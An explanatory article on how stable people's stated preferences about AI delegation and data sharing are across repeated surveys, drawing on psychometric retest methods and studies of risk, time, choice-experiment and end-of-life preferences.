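# How stable are people's stated preferences about what AI may do for them?

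## What does it mean for a preference to be stable?

A delegation preference is a person's view of which tasks or decisions an artificial intelligence (AI) system may handle for them, and with how much human control. A data-sharing preference is a person's view of who may receive which of their personal data, and for what purpose. Researchers and companies collect these views through surveys, ratings and settings pages, and developers increasingly use the answers to train or configure AI systems. In the simplest sense, a preference is stable if the person gives the same answer when asked again.

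Suppose a researcher asks a tenant whether an AI agent, a program that can read and send messages by itself, may reply to their landlord. The tenant says yes. A month later the researcher asks again, and the tenant says no.

The tenant's answers in March and April may differ because of measurement error, which is variation between answers that reflects no change in what the person wants. The tenant may have misread the question in March, tapped the wrong button, or felt so evenly torn that the answer was almost random. The difference may instead reflect true change, a lasting difference in what the person wants. Perhaps the agent promised the landlord an early rent payment, and the tenant is fed up with it. But if the April question came straight after three questions about data leaks, the likely explanation is context dependence, a regular difference in answers caused by wording, options,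 defaults or setting. In that case, the tenant would say yes again if the question were asked in the same context as in March.

Researchers classify the effects of context differently. Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, examined repeat interviews from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American households. They count the effects of question order and loaded wording as measurement error, because the researcher presumably wants the answer free of them. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, a study of choices between gambles, allows that a person may have a different "true" preference in each context. Anyone building an agent has a practical reason to separate context effects from random error, because averaging over more answers reduces random error but does not remove the bias from a leading question.

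Smith and Stephenson expect more true change on questions tied to fast-moving events, on matters people have not thought much about, and among people near the dividing line. Permissions for AI agents seem to fit this description well, though this is a guess based on the type of question, not a measurement.

### Stated, revealed and learned preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, a rating, a hypothetical choice or a written instruction. A revealed preference is what the person's actual choices suggest they want. A tenant who tells a researcher that an AI agent should not write to the landlord, but then lets one do so every week, has stated one preference and revealed another. Both may be stable, so a gap between them is not, on its own, evidence that either changes over time.

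Preference learning means training a model to predict or satisfy preferences from people's choices, ratings or instructions. In a common version, people compare two answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick (often with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into scores), and developers tune the language model to produce answers that score highly. Preferences collected in March can guide a model in April only to the extent that they help predict people's preferences in April, and a developer who collected one answer per person cannot check whether they do. Yet Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, describe a single round of questions as the standard approach to aligning AI with people's moral views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a critique of reinforcement learning from human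 feedback, raises the same concern about data annotation, benchmarks and content moderation, which all rest on the assumption that a rating measures something stable. Part of its case concerns non-attitudes, the answers people give to questions they have no opinion on.

### Asking twice

A test-retest study measures stability by asking the same people the same question at least twice. The simplest score is percentage agreement, the share of people who repeat their answer. Its weakness is that some answers match by chance. People who answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin each time would repeat their answer about half the time.

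Cohen's kappa subtracts the free part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is the agreement we would expect if the two sets of answers kept their overall shares of yes and no but were otherwise unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be low even when agreement is high, if nearly all the answers are the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two examiners who judged whether each of 60 dogs' left eyes was sound enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Because both examiners passed nearly every dog, chance alone would have produced 86% agreement, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the agreed verdicts split about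 evenly between pass and fail, kappa was 0.77, with agreement still at 88%.

The arithmetic is the same for one tenant answering on two dates as for the two examiners. Almost everyone would presumably answer no to a question such as "May an AI agent empty your savings account?" Its kappa could be very low even though nearly everybody gives the same answer both times. So a kappa is hard to interpret without the split of answers, and a percentage isn't much easier.

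For graded answers, say from 0 to 10, researchers usually compute a correlation, which is high when the people who scored high in March also score high in April. A shift that everybody shares does not affect the correlation. If five tenants answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in March and 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in April, the correlation is 1. The intraclass correlation compares the variance between people with the total variance, and its "absolute agreement" form counts the shared shift as disagreement. For the same five tenants it is 0.56. *Adaptation of the Safety Climate Survey*, which tests a patient-safety questionnaire, uses a customary scale on which values below 0.5 are poor, those up to 0.75 moderate, those up to 0.9 good and higher values excellent. On that scale the tenants' agreement is moderate. Kowalska and colleagues call the similar cut-offs for kappa somewhat arbitrary, and these seem no less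 so.

### Groups and individuals

Rank-order stability is how far people keep their position relative to one another between two measurements. Mean-level change is a shift in the group's average answer. The five tenants kept their order exactly while their average rose by two points. A group's average can also stay the same while its members change order.

*Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) analyses General Social Survey interviews with the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The share with "hardly any" confidence in the people running banks and financial institutions rose from 15% to 23% to 42%. Yet the stability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures only people's positions relative to one another, averaged 0.72. Confidence fell overall, but those who began with more confidence than others mostly still had more.

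The opposite case is easier to miss, because the headline figure does not move at all. Here are 100 imaginary tenants and the landlord question:

| | Yes in April | No in April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in March | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| No in March | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Support is 60% in both months, but 40 of the 100 tenants changed their answer. If every tenant had answered at random in April, with a 60% chance of yes, about 48 would have switched, so 40 is not far from what chance would produce. A company that wants one default setting for everybody could still use the overall result. But a personal agent that stored each tenant's March answer would, by April, be contradicting the latest answer of four tenants in ten. Two opinion polls with fresh samples, however large, can't show the company whether individuals changed their answers, because nobody answers twice.

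### What Cronbach's alpha leaves out

Many researchers report a different figure, Cronbach's alpha, as the reliability of a questionnaire. Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so, as *Recent proposals to estimate transient error within the classical test theory tradition* notes, it can't show whether answers are consistent across occasions. It measures how consistent the answers to a scale's questions are with one another, and it rises with both the average correlation between questions and the number of questions. A hundred questions that correlate at only 0.1 with one another have an alpha of about 0.92. A tenant who is furious with a chatbot on the day of the survey may answer all five questions about AI agents negatively. Those answers are consistent with one another, but they don't show how the tenant will feel months later.

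A scale can also give stable scores when its items barely correlate. Smith and Stephenson imagine a nonsense scale that adds up a person's year of birth, height, number of siblings and years of schooling. People would score nearly the same on it every time.

Real questionnaires show milder versions of both. In *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) gave 416 people the same personality questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. The questionnaire measures 25 narrow traits with four questions each. Across those traits, alpha and the retest correlation had a rank correlation of only 0.34. "Unconventionality" had an alpha of 0.54, which most textbooks would consider low, but a retest correlation of 0.78. "Sincerity" had a higher alpha, 0.83, but a lower retest correlation, 0.75.

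### From agreement to error

How much error does a given level of agreement imply? Assume that each tenant has a fixed true answer, yes or no, and that each time they respond the recorded answer is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other time. Two answers agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − *e*)², or if both are wrong, which has probability *e*². Agreement is therefore

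*a* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

and solving for the error rate (taking the solution below one half) gives

*e* = (1 − √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

If 82% of tenants repeat their answer, then 2*a* − 1 is 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and *e* is 10%. Substituting *e* back in gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Nearly one tenant in five switches answers, even though nobody has changed their mind and each answer is right nine times out of ten.

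The same example shows again that kappa needs careful interpretation, because it depends on how the tenants' true answers are split. If they split evenly, 10% error produces 82% agreement and a kappa of 0.64. If 95% of the tenants truly mean yes, the same error rate produces the same agreement but a kappa of about 0.25.

Error also distorts the group's total by moving an uneven split closer to 50/50. In an example from Birnbaum, 75% of people choose option A on each occasion and 20% switch between occasions. The estimated error rate is 11.3%, and the share who truly prefer A is about 82%. This calculation assumes that people who truly prefer A and people who truly prefer B make mistakes equally often. If they don't, the same data fit any true share from roughly 65% to 85%.

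Birnbaum applies this reasoning to repeats within one short session, when plausibly nobody's wishes have changed. That assumption is less plausible over a month. Smith and Stephenson work through a case in which 10% of people truly change and every answer also has a 10% chance of error. The observed rate of switching is 24.4%, well over double the real rate. About two thirds of the apparent switchers have not changed, while 1.8% of the whole sample have changed but look constant because an error hid the change. Someone who put the resulting agreement of 75.6% into the formula above would get an error rate of about 14%, because the formula counts all real change as error.

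One way to separate real changes of mind from errors is to ask the same question twice in March and twice in April, with enough other questions in between that the repeats don't stand out. Birnbaum (2013) explains the logic in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*. Suppose someone answers a question twice in each of 20 sessions, picking A both times in the first eight and B both times in the remaining twelve. They chose B 60% of the time, which could look like random choice with a 60% chance of B. But random choice would produce different answers within a session 48% of the time, and this person's answers never differ within a session. They changed their mind once and made no errors. In Smith and Stephenson's case, the switching rate would be 18% within a session and 24.4% a month apart. The share who truly changed is then (0.244 − 0.18) / 0.64, or 10%, which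 is the correct figure. Keswani and colleagues designed their study of moral choices this way, repeating six scenarios within every session, but few surveys about AI do the same.

### Three waves

The other way to separate random error from real change is to survey the same people a third time. Real change accumulates, but random error does not, since an answer from May is no more likely to contain a slip than one from April. Comparing correlations over short and long gaps therefore helps distinguish the two.

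The sociologist David Heise turned this into a model in 1969. Call the share of variance in the answers that reflects people's true positions the reliability, and call the correlation between true positions in two neighbouring waves the stability. The correlation between the recorded answers in waves 1 and 2 is then reliability times stability, and likewise for waves 2 and 3. Between waves 1 and 3 it is reliability times both stabilities. Multiply the first pair of correlations, divide by the long one, and the stabilities cancel:

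reliability = *r*12 × *r*23 / *r*13

stability from wave 1 to wave 2 = *r*12 / reliability

Suppose answers correlate at 0.60 between waves 1 and 2, 0.60 between waves 2 and 3, and 0.50 between waves 1 and 3. The 0.50 lies between the 0.60 we would expect if only measurement error lowered the correlations and the 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 we would expect if only real change did. Reliability is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72, and stability between adjacent waves is 0.60 / 0.72, or about 0.83. Most of the apparent instability in the 0.60 correlation therefore comes from measurement error.

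Direct estimates of this kind are scarce for delegation preferences, so we have to rely on comparable questions. Hout and Hastings applied the model to 265 items and found a median reliability of 0.92 for facts, such as age or schooling, and 0.66 for attitudes. They described beliefs and values as "far more stable than they are reliable", with very few stability estimates below 0.80 over two years. Antoun and Cernat (2026), in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, applied a five-wave version to household panels in seven countries and found reliabilities of about 0.94 for factual questions and 0.77 for self-assessments, such as satisfaction with work. If questions about AI agents are about as reliable as other attitude questions, a retest correlation of around 0.65 would be unsurprising even if nobody changed their mind. They may not be, since people have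 had very little time to settle their views on agents, compared with decades for work.

The model assumes that errors are independent from wave to wave, that reliability stays the same throughout (Antoun and Cernat hold the amount of error constant instead), and that wave 1 influences wave 3 only through wave 2. A tenant who bans the agent in April after a quarrel and returns to the old view in May violates the last assumption, and the model will treat the temporary change as error. According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, even minor departures from the assumed process can bias the result badly, and the estimates vary widely when stability is low. The worked example is also sensitive to small changes, since reliability would have been 0.80 if the long correlation had been 0.45 instead of 0.50.

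Hout and Hastings could not get a meaningful reliability estimate for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. Answers from 2010 were virtually uncorrelated with answers from 2006, so the formula divided by almost nothing and produced a reliability of 10, when the maximum is 1. The wording was the same in both years, but the 2008 election had changed who was running the executive branch, so people were answering about somebody else. "An AI agent" has the same problem, since the programs people had in mind two years ago could do far less than the ones they have in mind today.

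### Remembering the first answer

The assumption most likely to fail in a quick retest is that errors are independent. A tenant who remembers saying yes in March may say yes again in April to seem consistent or to save effort, and will then repeat any mistake in the first answer. Suppose a quarter of tenants copy their earlier answer and the rest still answer with 10% error. Agreement rises from 82% to 86.5%, and the formula gives an error rate of about 7% instead of 10%.

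In the three-wave model, memory of earlier answers can make the measurements look more reliable than they are and people's preferences look less stable. If memory raises the correlations between neighbouring waves from 0.60 to 0.65 but fades before it can affect the correlation between the first and third waves, estimated reliability rises to 0.85 and estimated stability drops to 0.77. Antoun and Cernat say that models of this type need no assumption about memory. That seems reasonable when interviews are a year or more apart, but not when they are a few weeks apart.

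In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) measured how long people remember their survey answers. Members of a German panel answered questions about environmental awareness on an 11-point scale, and four months later the researchers asked them what they had answered. People claimed to remember in 31% of cases. They recalled their exact answer in 34% of those cases, compared with 27% of cases where they said they were estimating, so memory added little by then. Memory matters more over shorter gaps. In an earlier experiment they cite, about 70% of people correctly repeated their answer after nine minutes, and about 40% did after two weeks.

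The usual advice on timing may be a little optimistic for the landlord question. Henry and colleagues favour a gap of about two weeks between interviews, long enough for people to forget their answers and too short for their views to really change. That is probably right for a hundred bland personality items, but a single vivid question about one's landlord is easier to remember. The first interview can also change the preference it measures, because a tenant who had never thought of having an AI agent write to the landlord may go home and try it.

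Some researchers show people their old answer instead of waiting for them to forget it. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the instructions they had written for an AI's behaviour in 2023, and asked whether the text still represented their preferences and whether they wanted to edit it. This prevents memory errors and gives people a fair chance to say what has changed, but their second answer is no longer independent of the first. Rettig and Struminskaya note that people who see their previous answer tend to accept it, which hides some of the change. Agreement will therefore tend to be higher in these studies than in blind retests.

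## How stable are the preferences that economists measure?

A tenant who lets an AI agent write to the landlord saves some time but risks the agent sending a mistake before the tenant can catch it. Economists and doctors have long studied other choices in which people weigh a benefit against risk or loss of control, and in many studies they asked the same people the same question more than once. This evidence is indirect, because nobody in these studies decided what an AI system may do, but it is still a reasonable guide to what a retest of the landlord question might find.

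### Risk

The largest collection of retests concerns risk preference, or appetite for risk. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues gathered 358 measures from 33 long-running panels, which they divided into 57 samples with 579,114 respondents in all. The measures are of three kinds. In self-reports, people say whether they are generally willing to take risks. In reports of behaviour, they say, for example, how many alcoholic drinks they had in the past week. In tasks, they choose between gambles or pump up a simulated balloon that may burst, often for real money.

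Bagaïni and colleagues separated error from change much as Heise's three-wave model does, but over many different intervals. Their model has three parameters. *R* is the reliability. Of the variance that is not error, a proportion *c* can change over time, and *s* is how strongly the changeable part carries over from one year to the next. The expected correlation after *t* years is

*r*(*t*) = *R* × [1 − *c* × (1 − *s*ᵗ)]

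With no gap the bracket equals 1, so even the answers from two interviews on the same day would correlate only at *R*. As the gap between interviews grows, the correlation falls towards *R* × (1 − *c*). If *R* is 0.6, *c* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.8, the correlation will be 0.54 after one year and 0.33 after ten, and it will never drop below 0.30.

Average reliability was 0.61 for self-reports, 0.60 for reported behaviour and only 0.25 for tasks. The three kinds of measure differed much less in how people changed over time, so the low retest correlations of tasks come mainly from measurement error. The figures for reported behaviour ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical matters, but smoking may be a poor guide to the stability of preferences, because addiction also keeps people smoking. Self-reports ranged only from 0.52 for risks at work to 0.66 for risks in leisure. They were most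 stable in middle age and, on average, slightly less stable than personality traits.

A survey question about AI agents is a self-report, so 0.6 is a better starting guess than 0.25. The 0.6 figure is also close to the median of 0.66 that Hout and Hastings found for attitudes in general.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, compared self-reports and tasks in the same people. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day completing 39 measures of risk taking, and 109 of them repeated the whole set six months later. The retest correlation averaged 0.68 for self-reports, 0.65 for reported behaviour and 0.46 for tasks. Task results were more stable than in the panels, perhaps because a supervised day in a study centre produces cleaner data. With only 109 people, though, the task figure is rather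 uncertain (95% interval 0.29 to 0.63).

Self-reports and tasks were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06. Measurement error lowers correlations, and the usual correction divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Applied to the averages, this gives 0.06 / √(0.68 × 0.46), or only about 0.11. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair separately and found that the gap remained. The tasks also correlated only weakly with one another (0.08), and when the researchers ranked people by their average position across all the tasks, the result looked almost like a random ranking. So a tenant who claims to be cautious and then gambles freely in an experiment hasn't necessarily given an unreliable answer, because the two methods seem to measure different things.

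Self-reports may be stable only because people have a fixed story about themselves, whether or not it is true. Frey and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with reports by people who knew the person, compared with about 0.1 for tasks. Friends may be repeating what the person has told them. But self-reported risk taking also correlated with drinking and smoking in this study, and together with the agreement from friends, this suggests that self-reports probably reflect more than a story people tell about themselves.

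*Measuring time and risk preferences*, however, tested two choice tasks and found them highly reliable, with "remarkably stable" results for individuals. Those results matched people's self-reported financial decisions but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other areas, which is a reason not to use a money gamble to set an AI agent's permissions.

### Money now or money later

Time preference is how much a person will give up to get something sooner. Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, measured it at a free tax-help centre in Boston in 2007 and 2008. People with low and moderate incomes made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and one person in ten received the sum they had picked in one of them. As a group, they made almost the same choices in the two years. About 55% preferred $35 today to $50 in a month, while only about 40% preferred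 $35 in six months to $50 in seven.

The 203 people who took part in both years and answered consistently within each were less steady. They repeated 73% of their choices, and the correlation between the two years was 0.46. An error rate of 16% per answer would produce this much agreement even if nobody's preferences had changed. Meier and Sprenger used tax records to check whether people changed their answers after losing a job, earning more or having a child. These events barely predicted changes in answers, so error is the more likely explanation for much of the switching. The 203 were older, better paid and better educated than those who did not return, so the figures may not hold for everyone who took part in 2007.

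Easier questions would have raised the 73% figure, as with the question about emptying a savings account. Meier and Sprenger give the example of a hundred extra choices between one cent now and $50 later, which would have added no information about anyone's patience.

Studies in this literature often find stable averages. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2016), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, followed one panel from 2013 to 2015 and found that all six of their measures were stable in the aggregate. But averages sometimes move. Wiegand's (2026) University of Oregon dissertation, *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, reports an experiment with two co-authors in which students answered seven surveys over twelve weeks. The students chose between 242 tickets in a later draw for $300 and a varying number of tickets in an earlier one.

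Of the 141 students who answered at least two surveys in a row, 92% at some point gave a different answer to the same choice two weeks later. That share is high partly because students could place each answer on any of 22 rows and had many opportunities to change it. Only 40% of the repeated answers were identical, but 69% were within six tickets of the earlier answer.

Of the 79 students who completed every survey, 59% became less patient and 32% became more patient. At first, 242 tickets in two weeks were worth just over 234 tickets now to these students. By the end, the same 242 tickets were worth about 228 now. Independent random errors would mostly cancel out in the average, so the shift was systematic. Wiegand and the co-authors suspect either a temporary drift in this group, whose surveys ran through final exams, or an effect of making the same choices repeatedly. If repetition was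 the cause, a company that asks its users every two weeks what an agent may do could be changing their answers by asking.

The drift also affects how we interpret broken plans. Some students planned to wait for the later draw, then took the earlier one when the time came. By the dissertation's estimate, 72% of this inconsistency came from a general change in patience since the plan was made, rather than from giving in to temptation. A tenant who overrides an instruction from March may likewise have changed their mind, and an agent would be wrong to treat the override as weakness and hold them to the old plan.

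Economists have retested social preferences too, such as willingness to give money away or to cooperate. Meier and Sprenger list three such studies, published in 2008 and 2012. The most relevant comparison for delegation would be a trust game, in which a player hands money to a stranger who may return some of it.

### Choosing between imaginary lives

Most questions about AI agents are hypothetical when people first answer them, and economists commonly ask hypothetical questions in two ways. In contingent valuation, people state a price, such as the least they would accept for their location data. In a choice experiment, they read descriptions of two or more options and pick one.

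In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to read pairs of short life stories, which differed in income, length of life, work and family, and say which life they would prefer for themselves. Four weeks later, the participants returned for a second round that included one pair they had already seen. The 2,051 people in this comparison chose the same story 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49.

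The researchers interpret the correlation of 0.49 by assuming that people sometimes follow a fixed preference and otherwise answer at random. Two answers are related only when both follow the preference, so the correlation equals the square of the share of answers that follow it. The square root of 0.49 is 0.70, so people behaved as if 30% of their answers were random. Half of those random answers would be the preferred story by chance, which makes the error rate 15%, close to the 16% for the Boston choices.

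The gap was four weeks in one study and a year in the other. If people were mostly changing their minds, we would expect much more switching after a year, so the similarity suggests that they mostly weren't. The questions and the people are too different for this to prove anything. The model also treats any real change within the four weeks as noise.

Noise also makes people seem to agree less than they do. On average, 71% of people pick the more popular story in a pair, but after removing noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that 80% prefer it. They also gave the pairs to GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. Its choices correlated with a person's at 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.22 for the choices of another randomly chosen person. The person's own answer from four weeks earlier was more strongly related than either, so an answer can be worth storing even if it is unstable.

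### Instructions for the end of life

An advance directive is a written instruction about medical treatment for a time when the patient can no longer decide. It resembles a standing permission for an AI agent more closely than a gamble does, because the person decides now and another party acts on the decision later, in circumstances nobody could fully describe beforehand.

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked people about end-of-life treatment more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Preferences were generally more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older adults without a serious illness. Refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. The reviewers did not calculate an overall figure because the studies differed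 so much in their questions, intervals and definitions of stability.

Eleven years later, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 seriously ill patients, and in ten of them at least half the patients changed their wishes. They argue that earlier reviews relied on studies that surveyed patients only twice, a short time apart, and that doctors should prepare families to make decisions on the spot instead of relying on old documents.

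Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if any answer changed at any point, and the studies asked between two and seven times. Suppose no patient ever changes their mind but each recorded answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The share who appear to change at least once in *n* askings is

1 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ

which is 18% for two askings and 52% for seven. Each extra asking adds a little under 7 percentage points on average. In the 15 better studies, Murali and colleagues found that each extra assessment went with 7 more percentage points of unstable patients (the 95% interval runs from 2 to 12). The length of follow-up made no detectable difference, whereas real change ought to build up over time. With only 15 studies, this is a hint and no more.

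Error can't explain all the changes, because some were linked to patients' recent experiences or moods. In one of the reviewed studies, patients who had recently been in hospital tended to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who felt hopeless became more likely to put quality of life ahead of living longer. Such changes may be temporary, in which case a directive written on a bad day would reflect the patient's mood rather than a lasting preference.

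One plausible reason ill people are steadier than healthy ones is that they know more about what they are choosing, while healthy people have to imagine it. A tenant who has never used an agent also has to imagine the choice, which suggests that first-time users' permissions will be less stable than those of experienced users. But illness does not make everyone steady. Two studies in the newer review found more change among cancer patients than among people with other serious illnesses, and the two reviews disagree on whether changes in health are associated with changes in wishes.

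Stability also depends on the treatment or goal in question. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people, 82 at the start, for 24 weeks and asked how important six goals were to them. The importance of living longer stayed the same for only 61%, compared with 80% or more for each of the other five goals, such as being comfortable or staying independent. People were also most divided about living longer. Between 32% and 43% called it important, while large majorities called the other goals important. When most people give the same answer, there is less room for switching. Still, 8% answered "don't know" about living longer, well above the average of 3%, so some people probably had no settled view.

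Medical evidence gives little support to the idea that broad values last longer than specific instructions. If they did, an agent could store "be careful with my money" and work out the details. Murali and colleagues found no difference in the rate of change between general goals and preferences about particular treatments, but there is little data on goals. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time*, mapped 39 studies in which 26 of the 48 preference measurements concerned specific treatments and only four concerned general goals of care.

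### Strong averages, weak individual scores

In the Boston experiment, people were more impatient about payments due today than about payments due in six months. The average size of this effect was nearly the same in both years, but individual scores for it correlated at only 0.36 between the years. How can a task give such consistent results for a group but describe its members so poorly?

Suppose 100 tenants rate their willingness to let an agent send messages, once with a chance to check each message first and once without. The check raises willingness by 10 points on average. Its true effect varies a little between tenants, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each tenant's effect is measured with an error that has a standard deviation of 4 points. The variance of the measured effects is 2² + 4² = 20, so the standard error of the average is √20 / √100, or about 0.45 points. The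 average effect is more than twenty times its standard error, so we would find it in any repeat of the experiment. But the reliability of the individual measured effects is only 4 / 20, or 0.20, so a tenant's result this month would be almost no help in predicting their result next month.

Now suppose the true differences between tenants are larger, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Reliability rises to 64 / 80, or 0.80, but the average becomes less precise, with a standard error of 0.89. Experimenters who look for clear average effects will therefore tend to prefer tasks in which everybody reacts alike, and those tasks are bad at measuring differences between people.

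Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in risk tasks, because a highly structured laboratory situation can overpower individual tendencies. But Frey and colleagues found that task scores varied about as much between people, relative to the average, as self-reports did, so a lack of visible spread is not the explanation. Much less of the variation in task scores than in self-reports remained six months later, so a larger part of it must have been error or something temporary. Tasks also measure skills such as handling numbers, and they usually need many trials to reveal a person's tendency.

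More measurements should help. If *k* measures capture the same thing and have independent errors, the reliability of their average is

*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

By this formula, a researcher would need seven tasks with a reliability of 0.25 to reach 0.70, but only two self-reports at 0.61 to reach 0.76. But averaging works only when the measures measure something in common. When Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one factor, its retest correlation hardly improved. A general factor, which drew mostly on self-reports and reported behaviour, reached 0.85, while the factors for particular areas, such as money or health, were much less stable. A company might therefore learn quite reliably from a long questionnaire that a tenant is cautious, and still be unsure whether the tenant wants an agent to write to the landlord.

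### How far the results transfer

What "an AI agent" refers to changes from year to year, unlike an offer of fifty dollars in a month, so retests of delegation preferences could show more real change than retests of preferences about money, even if measurement error is similar. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how similar each study's questions are to questions about delegating to AI, since none of these studies tested whether its results apply there.

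| Domain | Interval | Measure | Stability | Transfer to delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, self-reports | Six months (Frey and colleagues); many intervals (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Retest correlation; modelled reliability | 0.68; 0.61 | Fairly good for general caution about AI, weaker for a single permission |
| Risk, tasks | As above | As above | 0.46; 0.25 | Poor as a forecast for survey questions, but a warning against setting permissions from a game |
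| Time, money choices | One year (Meier and Sprenger) | Same choice; correlation | 73%; 0.46 | Moderate for the amount of error, poor for real change |
| Time, lottery tickets | Two weeks (Wiegand) | Same answer to within six tickets | 69% | Moderate, mainly as evidence that repeated asking may shift answers |
| Imaginary lives | Four weeks (Abdel Haq and colleagues) | Same choice; correlation | 74%; 0.49 | Good for hypothetical questions about unfamiliar agents |
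| End-of-life treatment, older review | Varied (Auriemma and colleagues) | Share of preferences that stayed the same | Over 70% in 17 of 24 studies | Good for the form of a standing permission, limited by the far higher stakes |
| End-of-life goals and treatment, newer review | Two to seven askings, up to six years (Murali and colleagues) | Share of patients who ever changed | At least half in 10 of 25 studies | Good for permissions that a company reviews often, with the same limit |

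## Do people hold a preference before they are asked?

When economists repeated questions about money or imaginary lives, people changed about a quarter of their answers, and random error could explain most of the changes. But an answer can only be an error if it differs from a preference the person already had. A tenant who had never thought about AI agents until the researcher called may not have had a preference about them.

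Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether people hold a preference before they are asked, but mostly in relation to questions about government policy, so the evidence is largely indirect. Two of the experiments involved AI. People compared chatbot answers in one and decided whether to follow an AI's advice in the other, but they weren't asked in either experiment what an AI may do for them.

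### Opinions that may not exist

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse estimated from votes in Congress that about 18 in 20 of its members would have taken the same side both times.

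People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should have been the better guide. Converse concluded that some people have a firm opinion on an issue and keep it, while the rest have none and answer as if at random. This account fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion on it. The account fitted other questions a little less well, probably because a few people really had changed sides.

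Suppose a share *x* of people hold firm and everyone else tosses a coin. Then

agreement = *x* + (1 − *x*) / 2

and agreement of 65%, or 13 in 20, means that only 30% have an opinion. But we could also assume that everybody has an opinion and that every answer has the same chance of being wrong. The error formula for yes-or-no questions then gives an error rate of about 23%. So the same 65% could mean that seven people in ten have no view, or that all of them have one and misreport it nearly a quarter of the time.

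If true opinion is evenly split, a third interview doesn't distinguish between the two assumptions, because under either one 47.5% of people will give the same answer all three times. But with four interviews, Converse's account implies that 26% of people will say yes twice and no twice, compared with 18% if everyone has an opinion and the same error rate.

Converse had another argument, which didn't depend on the pattern of switching. People who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on it, nearly as stable as people's loyalty to a political party. If the wording were at fault, it should have made their answers unstable too.

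### Blaming the questions

Achen (1975) replied that most of the people Converse had dismissed as having no opinion did have one, but the questions were too vague to capture it. For example, a tenant might be willing to let an agent arrange a repair but not discuss the rent. The question "May an AI agent write to your landlord?" doesn't separate the two, so the tenant may say yes in March and no in April without having changed their view. Achen estimated the effect of this vagueness in the earlier data and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers.

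But this model, like Heise's three-wave model, treats any variation that doesn't last as error, so its results don't distinguish people who have no opinion from people whose opinion the question measured poorly.

Averaging people's answers to many questions provides a better test, because if people answered at random, their averages would be no more stable than their single answers. In 2008 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder combined many questions on the same broad subject and found that people's combined positions were much more stable than their single answers. This would be unlikely if most people had no views. But it shows only that people have stable general leanings, such as caution about risk, which may be a poor guide to their views on a single question.

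People switch some of their answers even when there has been no time for anything to change. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, tested this with conjoint questions, which ask people to choose between two options that differ in several ways, such as two candidates with different ages, parties and policies. They reran eight published studies and, after five choices, repeated the first one with the left and right options swapped. On average, people picked the same option 77% of the time, ranging from 73.0% to 80.7% across the studies. By the error formula, about 13% of the answers were wrong. None of the 9,472 people in the team's surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

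In another survey, Clayton and colleagues waited about a week before asking the same questions again. People repeated 79.5% of their conjoint choices, so the longer gap doesn't seem to have made them less consistent. They repeated between 86.7% and 97.4% of their answers to ordinary questions about parties and policies. A permission with several conditions attached ("yes, but only for repairs, and show me first") is more like a conjoint question than a question about party loyalty, so a retest would probably find agreement closer to the conjoint figures.

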